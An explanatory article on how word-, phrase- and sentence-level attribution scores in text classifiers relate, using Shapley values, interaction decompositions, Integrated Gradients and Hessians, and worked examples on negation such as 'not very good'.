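# Consistency of word-level and phrase-level attributions in text classifiers

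## What it means for attributions to agree across words, phrases and sentences

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or legitimate for an email. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, and people can't read the reason for a decision from their millions or billions of learned parameters. Attribution methods explain a decision after it is made by dividing the text into parts and giving each part a number, called its attribution. The number measures how far that part moved the model's output towards a label, if positive, or away from it, if negative.

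Attributions can score fragments of words, whole words, phrases or clauses. Scores at different sizes often disagree about the same stretch of text, sometimes even on whether it counted for or against the label. Approximation error explains some of this disagreement, but much of it follows from how the scores are defined and would remain even if every score were computed exactly.

### What the classifier puts out

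For each label, the classifier produces a probability p. Researchers often convert p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), as Zheng, Deng and Zhang do in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2025). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of one half, so 0 is the decision threshold in a classifier with two labels. The output is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it.

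Log-odds and probability put texts in the same order, but the same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Moving from 0 to 2 in log-odds raises the probability from 50% to 88%, while moving from 2 to 3 adds only about seven points. On the probability scale, a word therefore appears to have little effect whenever the other words have already pushed the output close to 0 or 1.

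*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for explaining language models, offers both scales, logits and probabilities. Its default is the logits, the raw scores a network computes before it turns them into probabilities, because one label's probability can rise only if another's falls. With two labels, the difference between their logits is the log-odds, but with more than two, the user has to decide what to compare. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a paper on financial text, scores each label separately. It also describes scoring the difference between two labels' probabilities, which shows what moved the output towards one label and away from the other.

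### Tokens, words and sub-sentences

A language model processes text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Many common words are single tokens, but rarer words are split into pieces. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that a blood pressure reading such as 68/40 also splits into several tokens. Its main analysis uses attributions to whole words, and it repeats the analysis on tokens to check whether using words reduces accuracy. Poché and colleagues also use words by default, arguing that fragments are hard to interpret.

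Analysts have to choose a unit even below the phrase level. In Zheng and colleagues' example, "raining cats and dogs", one analyst scores "rain" and "-ing" separately and another scores "raining" as one item. Each analyst has chosen a partition, a division of the text into non-overlapping units that each receive one score. Zheng and colleagues point out that no partition is universally accepted, and *CafGa* (2025) lets users define the units themselves.

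Sub-sentences are the level above words, and include any phrase or clause inside a sentence. A parse tree, which is a diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure, is a natural source of them. It joins words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases until it reaches the whole sentence. In "not very good", the tree joins "very" to "good" and then "not" to "very good".

### Masking and the subset score

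To find out what a word contributes, researchers compare the model's output with and without it. The usual technique is masking, which replaces the absent word with a placeholder. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a worked example from the Python library shapiq, uses a special mask token. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) mentions two other options, a constant value or material that a second model fills in. The fully masked text is the baseline against which everything else is measured.

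The subset score v(S) is the model's output when only the words in the set S remain and the rest are masked, minus its output on the baseline. The empty set therefore always scores 0. If N is the full set of words, v(N) is the score of the complete text. A text made mostly of mask tokens is unlike ordinary prose, and using a different placeholder or another way of hiding words can change every number that follows.

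The complete text in this example is "not very good", a phrase Schnake and colleagues use to illustrate their method. The log-odds for "positive" in this table are invented. They put the baseline exactly on the decision threshold, where a real model's baseline need not be.

| Words kept | v(S), log-odds | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 50% |
| not | −0.5 | 38% |
| very | 0 | 50% |
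| good | +2 | 88% |
| not very | −0.5 | 38% |
| not good | −1.5 | 18% |
| very good | +3 | 95% |
| not very good | −1.4 | 20% |

The effect of each word in the table depends on the other words in the text. Adding "good" raises the classifier's score by 2 in an empty text and by 3 in a text that already contains "very", but lowers it by 1 in a text that contains "not". "Very" has no effect by itself, raises the score of "good" by 1, and makes "not good" slightly milder. Effects that appear only when certain words occur together are called interactions. Because of them, a single attribution per word has to be some kind of average.

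### The Shapley value

The most common such average comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For text, the players are the words, and v(S) is the payoff for a group of words S. A word's attribution is the change in the output when that word is added to the masked text, averaged over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time.

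Three words have six orders. For "good" they give:

| Order of entry | Output before "good" | Output after "good" | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good, not, very | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| good, very, not | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| very, good, not | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| not, good, very | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| not, very, good | −0.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| very, not, good | −0.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

The changes add up to 4.2, and a sixth of that is +0.7, the Shapley value of "good". The general formula groups together the orders in which the same words S come before word i, with n for the number of words in the text:

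$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. For "good", the share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only "not", 1/6 when it contains only "very", and 1/3 when it contains both. Using these shares as weights again gives 2/3 − 1/6 + 1/2 − 0.3 = 0.7.

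The same calculation gives +0.2 for "very" and −2.3 for "not". The three values sum to −1.4, the score of the whole text. Attributions calculated this way always sum to the output on the text minus the output on the baseline, because the changes in any single order add up to that difference and averaging over orders preserves the total. This property is called completeness, though Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) call it efficiency in *groupShapley*, and Schnake and colleagues call it conservation.

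Completeness fixes the total attribution on whichever scale the analyst chooses, but each word's share of that total does not carry over to other scales. The three values become +0.11 for "good", +0.02 for "very" and −0.43 for "not" when they are computed from the table's probabilities. "Very" drops from more than a quarter of the weight of "good" to less than a sixth. Word scores and phrase scores can be meaningfully compared only if both use the same output scale and baseline.

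The values are hard to compute exactly in practice because a text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, so a twenty-word sentence already requires more than a million masked texts. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes two standard estimators for text classifiers, random sampling and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum of word scores to the outputs on sampled masks, under the constraint that the scores satisfy completeness.

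### Three kinds of agreement

In "not very good", the phrase "very good" has a summed score of +0.9, the total of its two words' Shapley values (0.2 + 0.7). The table also lists a separate score of +3 for the phrase, which is the output when only those two words remain.

Additive agreement requires a group's own score to equal the sum of its members' scores. Here the two differ widely, 3 against 0.9. They are equal for the complete text because completeness guarantees it. They are almost equal for "not good", at −1.5 against −1.6, but only because two influences of the word "very" with opposite signs happen to nearly cancel. A near match like this is not evidence that the model handles the two words as a unit.

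Sign agreement is a weaker requirement. The two scores may differ in size as long as both count for the label or both count against it, so +3 and +0.9 pass. They pass only because of how the phrase was scored. If we instead delete "very good" from the full text and measure how much the output drops, the phrase scores −1.4 minus −0.5, or −0.9, which has the opposite sign to the summed score of +0.9. Many displays use one colour for each sign, so the phrase's colour would depend on a scoring choice that the display does not show.

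Partition agreement means that a unit's score does not depend on how the rest of the text is divided into units. "Not" scores −2.3 when "very" and "good" are separate units. If "very good" is added or removed as one unit, only two orders are possible. "Not" changes the output by −0.5 when it comes first and by −4.4 when it comes second, so its score becomes the average, −2.45, even though the text and the model are the same.

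Completeness requires the 0.15 that "not" has lost to go to other units. Here it goes to "very good", which now receives +1.05, whereas its members' scores added up to +0.9. Additive and partition agreement are linked because, if merging some words left every other unit's score unchanged, completeness would require the merged unit's score to equal the sum of its members' scores. Zheng and colleagues define an attribution conflict as a mismatch between a group's score under one partition and the sum of its members' scores under another.

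"Aggregation-level consistency" would describe all of this, but it is not an established term, and "consistency" already has a technical meaning in the field. The survey on combinatorial optimization lists consistency among the properties that single out the Shapley value, alongside missingness and completeness (which it calls local accuracy). Consistency in this sense compares two models rather than relating words to phrases. If a feature's effect is at least as large in the second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not be smaller in the second.

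Researchers disagree about whether additive agreement is desirable. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) require that a phrase's importance not be the sum of its words' importance. They argue that a sum spreads the negative force of "not interesting" over two words and hides that it comes from their combination. Zheng and colleagues regard conflict between word and phrase scores as a natural feature of trained models that an explanation should account for. They contrast this view with Faith-Shap, a 2023 method by Tsai and colleagues, which they say uses a squared-error penalty to push a group's score towards the sum.

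Summing word scores needs no further runs of the model and preserves the total. Jullum and colleagues call it a natural approach and cite their own earlier papers that used it, but they see no reason to prefer it because the sum does not generally equal the group's own Shapley value. The objection from Jin and colleagues is persuasive if phrase scores are meant to show how words combine, since a phrase score that always equalled the sum would add nothing to the word scores. The objection is much weaker when an analyst only wants to combine scores for reporting, such as adding those for "rain" and "-ing" to give one figure for "raining".

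### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Settling a dispute about phrase scores requires an outside standard for what a phrase conveys. Most work in this area uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). Earlier sentiment datasets usually had one label per sentence or document, and Socher and colleagues write that evaluating how well a model handles composition is "close to impossible" with such labels.

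The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains 215,154 distinct phrases from 11,855 parse trees, which a parser produced from 10,662 sentences of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. Three crowdworkers rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. In "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny", the ratings are negative for "disturbing", positive for "funny" and positive for the whole sentence. Most sentences lean clearly one way, whereas a large share of the phrases are neutral. The phrase labels also improved the classifiers of the time. The best model published with the treebank, a recursive neural network that works its way up the parse tree, reached 79.8% accuracy at telling positive sentences from negative ones when trained on sentence labels alone, and 85.4% when trained on labels for every node of the tree.

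To study negation, Socher and colleagues built a set of 21 positive and 21 negative sentences, each paired with its negation. A year later, *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* used the phrase ratings to test whether words like "not" simply flip the sign of the sentiment that follows.

The phrase ratings are useful for attribution research because attribution scores can be checked against them. Jin and colleagues trained their classifiers on SST sentences without the phrase ratings, computed a score for every phrase in the parse tree, and measured how well those scores correlated with the human ones. The most widely used version of SST, SST-2, keeps only positive and negative sentences, while SST-5 has five grades and includes the sub-sentences. Researchers have used the dataset across several generations of models. Zheng and colleagues tested on it with BERT-large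 and LLaMA, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) still uses SST-2, with a Llama model.

The SST ratings favour scores for a phrase on its own, however, because the raters judged each phrase without seeing its sentence, as Schnake and colleagues stress. Someone shown "very good" alone would call it strongly positive, which fits the +3 in the running example. The +0.9 and the −0.9 would both match that rating less well, even though each correctly measures the phrase's part in a negative text. Schnake and colleagues therefore also use the Movie Reviews dataset, whose annotators saw the whole review when they marked the passages that support its label.

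## How neighbouring words reverse a classification

In the running example, "very good" scores +3 and "not very good" scores −1.4. Adding "not" lowers the output by 4.4, although "not" alone scores only −0.5. The other −3.9 comes from interactions between "not" and the words beside it. To find out which words interact with "not", we can split the output into one amount for every combination of words.

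### Splitting the output into interactions

The amount that belongs to a set of words T is its interaction, I(T). For one word it is simply the word's own subset score. For two words it is their joint score minus what each scores alone. For three words it is the joint score minus everything that the single words and the pairs already account for. Carrying out these subtractions for a set of any size gives an alternating sum over its subsets, known as inclusion and exclusion:

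$$I(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S)$$

A subset counts positively if it lacks an even number of T's words and negatively otherwise. Schnake and colleagues call I(T) the Harsanyi dividend, its name in game theory. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, call the full list of these values the Möbius transform.

| Words in T | Calculation | I(T) |
| --- | --- | --- |
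| not | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | +2 |
| not, very | −0.5 − (−0.5) − 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2 | −3 |
| very, good | 3 − 0 − 2 | +1 |
| not, very, good | −1.4 − (−0.5) − (−1.5) − 3 + (−0.5) + 0 + 2 | −0.9 |

The seven values add up to −1.4, the score of the full text. The score of any part of the text is likewise the sum of the interactions whose words are all in that part. For example, the score of "very good" is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. The masked outputs can therefore be rebuilt exactly from the interactions.

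The three-word value of −0.9 is the hardest to interpret. "Very" adds 1 to the score of "good" but only 0.1 to the score of "not good". Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.9, which means that "not" cancels most of the emphasis "very" would add.

A real model can show a similar pattern. When Schnake and colleagues decomposed the output of BERT, a 2018 language model, on "not very good", the terms for "not" with "good" and for all three words were stronger than the rest. They obtained these terms by tracing the prediction back through the network's layers, not by masking words, so the resemblance to the invented table is only qualitative.

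The number of interactions grows as fast as the number of masked texts, but most interactions may be negligible. Kang and colleagues computed the full set for inputs of about twenty features, including sentences given to a BERT sentiment classifier, and found that a few thousand values reproduced the masked outputs almost perfectly. The values for large sets of words are also the least reliable. According to *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), small noise in the output can change them considerably. A three-word interaction combines eight outputs, counting the baseline, so an error of 0.1 in each could shift it by as much as 0.8, nearly the size of the −0.9 in the table.

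### The condition for a reversal

Suppose the words in S are already present and a word w joins them. This switches on the word's own effect and every interaction between w and words in S:

$$v(S\cup\{w\})-v(S)=I(\{w\})+\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq S}I(T\cup\{w\})$$

The label flips when this total has the opposite sign to the score of S and is larger in size. This assumes that the baseline is exactly on the decision threshold, as in the example. Otherwise, the comparison must use the score of S plus the baseline's log-odds.

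Adding "not" to "very good" changes the score by −0.5 − 3 + 0 − 0.9 = −4.4, which outweighs the original +3. The label flips because of the −3 interaction between "not" and "good". Without that interaction, the change would be only −1.4 and the text would stay positive at +1.6. Without the three-word term (−0.9), the change would be −3.5, which is still enough to flip the label.

Kang and colleagues give an example from BERT fine-tuned on film reviews. The model gave "Her acting never fails to impress" a sentiment score of +0.98, which fell to −0.96 when they masked "never". "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative effect alone, but their interaction was strongly positive. Including "never" raised the score by 1.94 even though the word's own effect was negative, so its interactions with other words must have added more than 1.94.

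*Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (2022) calls a negation important only if removing it changes the sentiment of the sentence. The negation in "I got a headache watching this meaningless downer" is unimportant by this definition, because the other words are negative enough to keep the sentence negative without "meaningless". In the paper, giving the classifier an automatically generated restatement without the negation raised its result on sentences containing negation from 93.0 to 94.8.

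We can't work out the effect of "not" once and then apply it to every phrase. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) tested two fixed rules for negation against human ratings, reversing the sign of a word's score and shifting the score by a constant amount, and found that neither fits. Words with similar ratings of their own can produce very different negated phrases, with ratings of −0.542 for "never good", −0.112 for "never easy" and +0.666 for "never better". The running example breaks both rules too. A sign reversal would put "not very good" at −3, and a constant shift would move "good" and "very good" equally, but "not" moves them by −3.5 and −4.4.

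### AND interactions and OR interactions

The values in the table are AND interactions, which take effect only when every word in the set is present. Zheng and colleagues illustrate them with "raining cats and dogs". A model that has learned the idiom may treat the four words together as meaning heavy rain, and masking any one of them removes that effect.

In "This movie is boring and disappointing", by contrast, either adjective is enough to make the review negative. An OR interaction describes this case with an effect that disappears only when all the words in a set are masked. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) shows that OR interactions alone can also reproduce the model's output on every masked version of a text.

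Suppose that "boring" scores −2, "disappointing" scores −2 and the two together still score −2. In AND terms, each word has an effect of −2 and the pair has an interaction of −2 + 2 + 2 = +2. In OR terms, either word or both together trigger a single effect of −2. Both accounts fit all the outputs, but a reader could easily mistake the +2 in the first for praise, when it only corrects for counting the same criticism twice.

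An OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped. Zheng and colleagues use both, dividing each masked output into an AND part and an OR part so that the total size of the interactions is as small as possible. This usually gives a shorter explanation, but the division reflects a preference for few interactions as well as the model's behaviour. Everywhere else in the running example, I(T) means the AND form.

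### Negation, emphasis, contrast and redundancy

These relations between words affect the interactions differently. The scores below for "not good" and "very good" come from the running example, and the others are invented in the same way.

| Relation | Text | Words' own scores | Interaction | Joint score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | not good | −0.5, +2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Negation | not bad | −0.5, −2 | +3 | +0.5 |
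| Emphasis | very good | 0, +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Redundancy | boring, disappointing | −2, −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Contrast | dull but moving | −2, 0, +2.5 | +2 (all three words) | +2.5 |

An emphasis interaction has the same sign as the word it strengthens, and a negation interaction has the opposite sign to the word it negates. In the contrast example, the interaction occurs only when "but" and both adjectives are present, and it cancels the effect of the adjective before "but". Every pairwise interaction in that row is zero.

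The signs of the word and interaction scores don't always show whether a phrase reverses the classification of its words. "Not bad" and "boring, disappointing" both have two negative words and a positive interaction. In "not bad", the interaction is larger than the two word scores combined, so the total is positive. In "boring, disappointing", the adjectives are redundant, and the interaction only brings the total back to the score of one adjective. A display that colours interactions by sign would show both cases the same way.

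Schnake and colleagues tested contrast on 410 sentences of the form "A but B" from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. BERT classified 84.63% of them correctly from the whole sentence and 84.39% from B alone, a net difference of one sentence. This suggests that A hardly affected the label. However, the sentences were chosen so that B had the same sentiment as the whole and A had the opposite one, which favoured B. Accuracy also does not measure how far A moved the log-odds without changing the label.

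### How the output scale creates and hides interactions

An interaction is a difference between differences, so it depends on the scale of the output. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a statistics paper about social networks, distinguishes conceptual interactions, which are present in the model's underlying score, from mechanical ones, which come only from converting that score into a probability.

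If two words each add 2 to the log-odds and together add 4, they have no interaction on the log-odds scale. From a starting probability of 50%, either word alone raises the probability to 88%, and both together raise it to 98%, so the interaction on the probability scale is 98 − 88 − 88 + 50 = −28 points. The words appear redundant only because a probability can't rise above 100%.

Conversely, two words that reinforce each other in log-odds can show no interaction once the curve converts log-odds to probabilities. If each word alone adds 1 to the log-odds and the pair adds 3.2, the interaction is +1.2. In probabilities, starting from 50%, each word alone gives 73% and the pair gives 96%, so the interaction is 96 − 73 − 73 + 50 = 0.

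In "not very good", the interaction between "not" and "good" is −58 percentage points and the three-word interaction is −6. The second is about a tenth of the first, compared with almost a third in log-odds, so an analyst working in probabilities might dismiss the lost emphasis as noise. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) describes a related disagreement outside text, in simple statistical models such as one a bank might use for credit decisions. The Shapley values of the model's input features can disagree depending on whether its output is expressed as log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision.

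The classification reverses whether the score is expressed in log-odds or as a probability. A drop from +3 to −1.4 in log-odds is the same change as a drop from 95% to 20% in probability, and both cross the threshold. The choice of scale affects only which words the reversal is attributed to, which is a reason to prefer log-odds unless the user specifically wants to explain probabilities.

### Integrated Hessians

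Masking every subset is expensive, and Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, use derivatives instead. Their starting point is Integrated Gradients, an attribution method from 2017. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to the real text and adds up how strongly the output responds to word i along the way. This gives an attribution for word i that depends on the other words. Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure a second time, to that attribution, and so measures how much word j contributed to the importance of word i. For two different words the result is

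$$\Gamma_{i,j}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

where f is the model's output, x the input and x′ the baseline. The second derivative measures whether changing one word alters the effect of changing the other. Many networks contain ReLU units, which are made of straight-line pieces and have no usable second derivative, so the method first replaces them with a smooth approximation. The values satisfy completeness once each word's value with itself is included.

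These values are not the I(T) of the earlier table. To compare the two, suppose that the words of "not very good" fade in gradually, and that each interaction grows in proportion to the product of how far its words have faded in. Integrated Hessians would then give:

| | not | very | good | Row total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | −1.35 | −0.10 | −0.85 | −2.3 |
| very | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.2 |
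| good | −0.85 | +0.15 | +1.40 | +0.7 |

The nine cells sum to −1.4, and in this idealised case the row totals are the words' Shapley values. The signs for "not" with "good" and "very" with "good" are as expected. However, the method has no cell for three-word interactions, so it spreads the −0.9 over all nine cells, and "not" with "very" gets −0.10 although their own interaction is zero. Half of the −3 ends up on the diagonal. Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal as each word's main effect after subtracting its interactions, but here "not" gets −1.35 there, compared with −0.5 alone.

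They tested the method on two classifiers trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 91% accuracy on held-out reviews, and a convolutional network, an older design that they trained from scratch, reached 82%. For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The convolutional network predicted negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Word scores alone would have shown that the models differed, but the interactions also suggest that they differed because only DistilBERT had learned the negation.

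In DistilBERT, "painfully" had a negative attribution, but "painfully funny" had a large positive interaction. The word seems to emphasise "funny" here, though it is unpleasant on its own. A sentence with several negative adjectives about one film showed redundancy. Each adjective interacted negatively with "movie", but the adjectives interacted positively with one another, as in the invented "boring, disappointing" example.

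These text results come from individual sentences, so they don't show how common each pattern is. The systematic tests used simulated data with known interactions. In those tests, Integrated Hessians identified the important pairs faster than every alternative except an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, which matched it but requires much more computation.

### Distance, grammar and idioms

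If models combine words even roughly as grammar does, interactions should be strongest among words that a reader would group together. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, using GPT-2 and BERT on Wikipedia text. GPT-2 predicted the next token and BERT predicted a masked one, so the results concern how language models use context in general rather than classification in particular.

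For each pair of tokens, the measure compares the output on the full text with the outputs after removing one token, the other, and both. This resembles a pair interaction, but the rest of the text stays in place. In the running example, "not" and "good" would get −1.4 − 3 + 0.5 + 0 = −3.9 with "very" present, rather than −3. The measure also discards the sign, so it can't distinguish negation from emphasis. It uses probabilities, so some of the interactions may be mechanical.

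Distance had the largest influence on how strongly two tokens interacted. In both models, interactions steadily weakened as the tokens moved further apart and as the pair moved further from the token to be predicted. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs at the same distances when testing the effect of grammar. Pairs separated by fewer grammatical links in the parsed sentence tended to interact more strongly. This correlation was clearer in BERT than in GPT-2, particularly for words far apart in the sentence.

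Tokens belonging to the same fixed expression, such as "break a leg", also interacted more than average. In BERT this held across distances, while in GPT-2 it appeared mainly when the tokens were further from each other and from the prediction. Pieces of a single word interacted less than other pairs in BERT, possibly because each piece is easy to predict from the rest. Strong interaction is therefore a reasonable sign of an idiom but a poor test of whether two tokens form one word.

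### Negation in current models

The measured sentiment examples above come from BERT and related models. Tests published in 2026 cover much newer models but use questions and sentence completions instead of sentiment classification. They are still relevant to the condition for a reversal because they compare a model's preferred answer before and after a negation is added.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not". Each pair had one right answer for the plain prompt and another for the negated one. The models preferred the right answer on at least 92% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Even so, adding the negation shifted their preference in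 the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs.

In most of the failures, "not" shifted the model's preference in the right direction, but too little to reverse it. Zhou and colleagues trace part of the problem to late layers that promote familiar associations and work against the negation. Disabling attention, the mechanism that carries information between words, in those layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model after seeing the results, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

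Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found the same weakness in commercial models, which may still answer "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. Their benchmark has 105,048 examples built from six existing datasets, with negations such as "not", "never" and "by no means". The eight models repeated their original answer to the negated version of 37% to 71% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

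Repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in its original answer. A person might expect the opposite, since knowing the answer ought to make it easier to exclude, but the reversal condition makes the result less surprising. A stronger original preference needs a larger opposing effect, and the effect of negation evidently doesn't grow enough to overcome it. In a classifier, negation would therefore be most likely to fail where the words around "not" strongly favour one class.

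The two teams disagree about what happens inside the models. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative of the same type. Zhou and colleagues also find some suppression, but conclude that models mainly form a new representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" means something like "solid". The teams studied different prompts and mostly different models, so both could be right about their own cases.

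The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy for the same negation written as a prefix and as the word "not". Word-level attributions also treat the two forms differently. They can show an interaction between "not" and "happy", but they give "unhappy" a single score that includes the negation, unless the analyst splits the word into smaller pieces.

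## Building group scores by adding up smaller ones

Attribution methods can score units smaller than a piece of a word. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. XLNet-base, a 2019 model, uses 768 numbers per token. Methods based on derivatives score each of these numbers separately. To get a score for a word or phrase, an analyst must combine these separate scores, and the rule for combining them can change both the sign and the size of a phrase's score.

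### From embedding dimensions to sentences

Integrated Gradients, the method that Integrated Hessians applies twice, gives embedding dimension i the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where f is the model's output, x the embeddings of the text and b a baseline such as all zeros. The integral averages the output's response to dimension i along the line from b (α = 0) to x (α = 1), and the factor in front is the distance that dimension travels. A derivative taken only at the finished text could mislead, because a confident classifier may barely respond to small changes even in a decisive word.

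In the idealised case used for Integrated Hessians, where the words of "not very good" fade in together, the output at strength α changes with respect to "not" at the rate −0.5 − 3α − 0.9α². The average of this rate from 0 to 1 is −0.5 − 1.5 − 0.3 = −2.3, which is also the word's Shapley value. The same calculation gives +0.2 for "very" and +0.7 for "good", again matching their Shapley values. In a real network, averaging the rate and computing the Shapley value usually give different numbers.

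Completeness follows from the chain rule. A small increase in α moves every dimension a little, and the resulting change in the output is the sum of each dimension's movement times its derivative. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha=f(x)-f(b)$$

A token's score is the sum of its dimensions' scores, a word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and a sentence's score is the sum of its words' scores. The total is the same however we group the numbers, so the scores are consistent across levels.

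This is true of any list of numbers, even a meaningless one. Completeness also requires the total for the whole text to equal a change in the model's output, which is −1.4 in the example. It doesn't constrain the total for a phrase within the text, so the word scores for "very good" can sum to +0.9 even though the phrase's own score is +3.

### Sum, mean, maximum and L2 norm

Many researchers combine scores in some other way. The mean divides the sum by the number of members, the maximum keeps only the highest score, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Applied to the word scores −2.3, +0.2 and +0.7, they give:

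| Unit | Sum | Mean | Maximum | L2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | −2.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 | 2.3 |
| very good | +0.9 | +0.45 | +0.7 | 0.73 |
| not very good | −1.4 | −0.47 | +0.7 | 2.41 |
| "not" and "very good" added together | −1.4 | −1.85 | −1.6 | 3.03 |

Completeness requires the last row to be −1.4, so only the sum satisfies it. The mean has the same sign as the sum, but dividing by the number of words shrinks the scores of long groups. "Good" scores +0.7, and adding a neutral word such as "film" would halve that to +0.35. The mean also depends on the order in which words are combined. Averaging "very" and "good" first, then averaging the result with "not", gives −0.93, while averaging all three words at once gives −0.47.

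The maximum gives the whole text a score of +0.7, although the classifier labels it negative, because one positive word is enough to make a group's score positive. The L2 norm has no sign, and adding a word to the group can't lower it. It is consistent across levels because the squared scores add up (2.3² + 0.73² ≈ 2.41²), but only if the analyst uses it at every level.

The L2 norm is most common at the bottom level, where it turns the scores for a token's embedding dimensions into one number. It can rank words differently than a sum does. Suppose "very" had two dimensions scoring +0.7 and −0.5, and "good" had two scoring +0.4 and +0.3. Their sums would be +0.2 and +0.7, which puts "good" first. Their L2 norms would be 0.86 and 0.50, which puts "very" first because its large scores have opposite signs and cancel only in the sum.

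The rule matters more when words have many pieces. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) gives the example "evlerimizden" ("from our houses"), which a tokenizer can split into "ev", "ler", "imiz" and "den". If each piece had an L2 norm of 1, the word would score 4 by summing the norms, 2 by taking one norm over all the pieces' dimensions together, and 1 by taking the mean or maximum of the norms. Summing norms can therefore give a word a higher importance score just because the tokenizer split it.

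### Rules in recent papers

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace how each sentence a model writes depends on the prompt and on the model's earlier sentences. For gradient-based scores, they measure the influence of every earlier token on every generated token, then average over all the token pairs that link two sentences. Averaging prevents long sentences from dominating, but a decisive "not" among nineteen neutral words then contributes only a twentieth of its score to the average.

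They then set negative influences to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. They argue that negative values would flip signs and cancel one another as influence passes from sentence to sentence. Because they average before setting negatives to zero, "not very good", with a mean of −0.47, gets a score of 0. Removing the negative word score first would leave a mean of +0.3.

Their own test gives little support for discarding the negative scores. On Qwen 3 8B, when influence was measured by replacing whole sentences, one error measure was 0.214 with raw scores, 0.212 without the negative scores, and 0.186 when the scores were also rescaled. Nearly all the improvement came from rescaling. With gradient-based scores, the three versions differed by less than 0.01.

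*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) introduces a small network that learns from human annotations which words matter, and compares it with thirteen existing methods. Because the annotators marked whole words, Mihaila gives each word the maximum score among its pieces. Mihaila also drops negative scores before selecting each existing method's top words, which is risky for negation. If we explain the label "negative" for "not very good", the signs reverse to +2.3, −0.2 and −0.7, and only "not" is kept. A human annotator would probably mark "good" as well. Mihaila acknowledges that token scores may miss the meaning of phrases such as "not bad".

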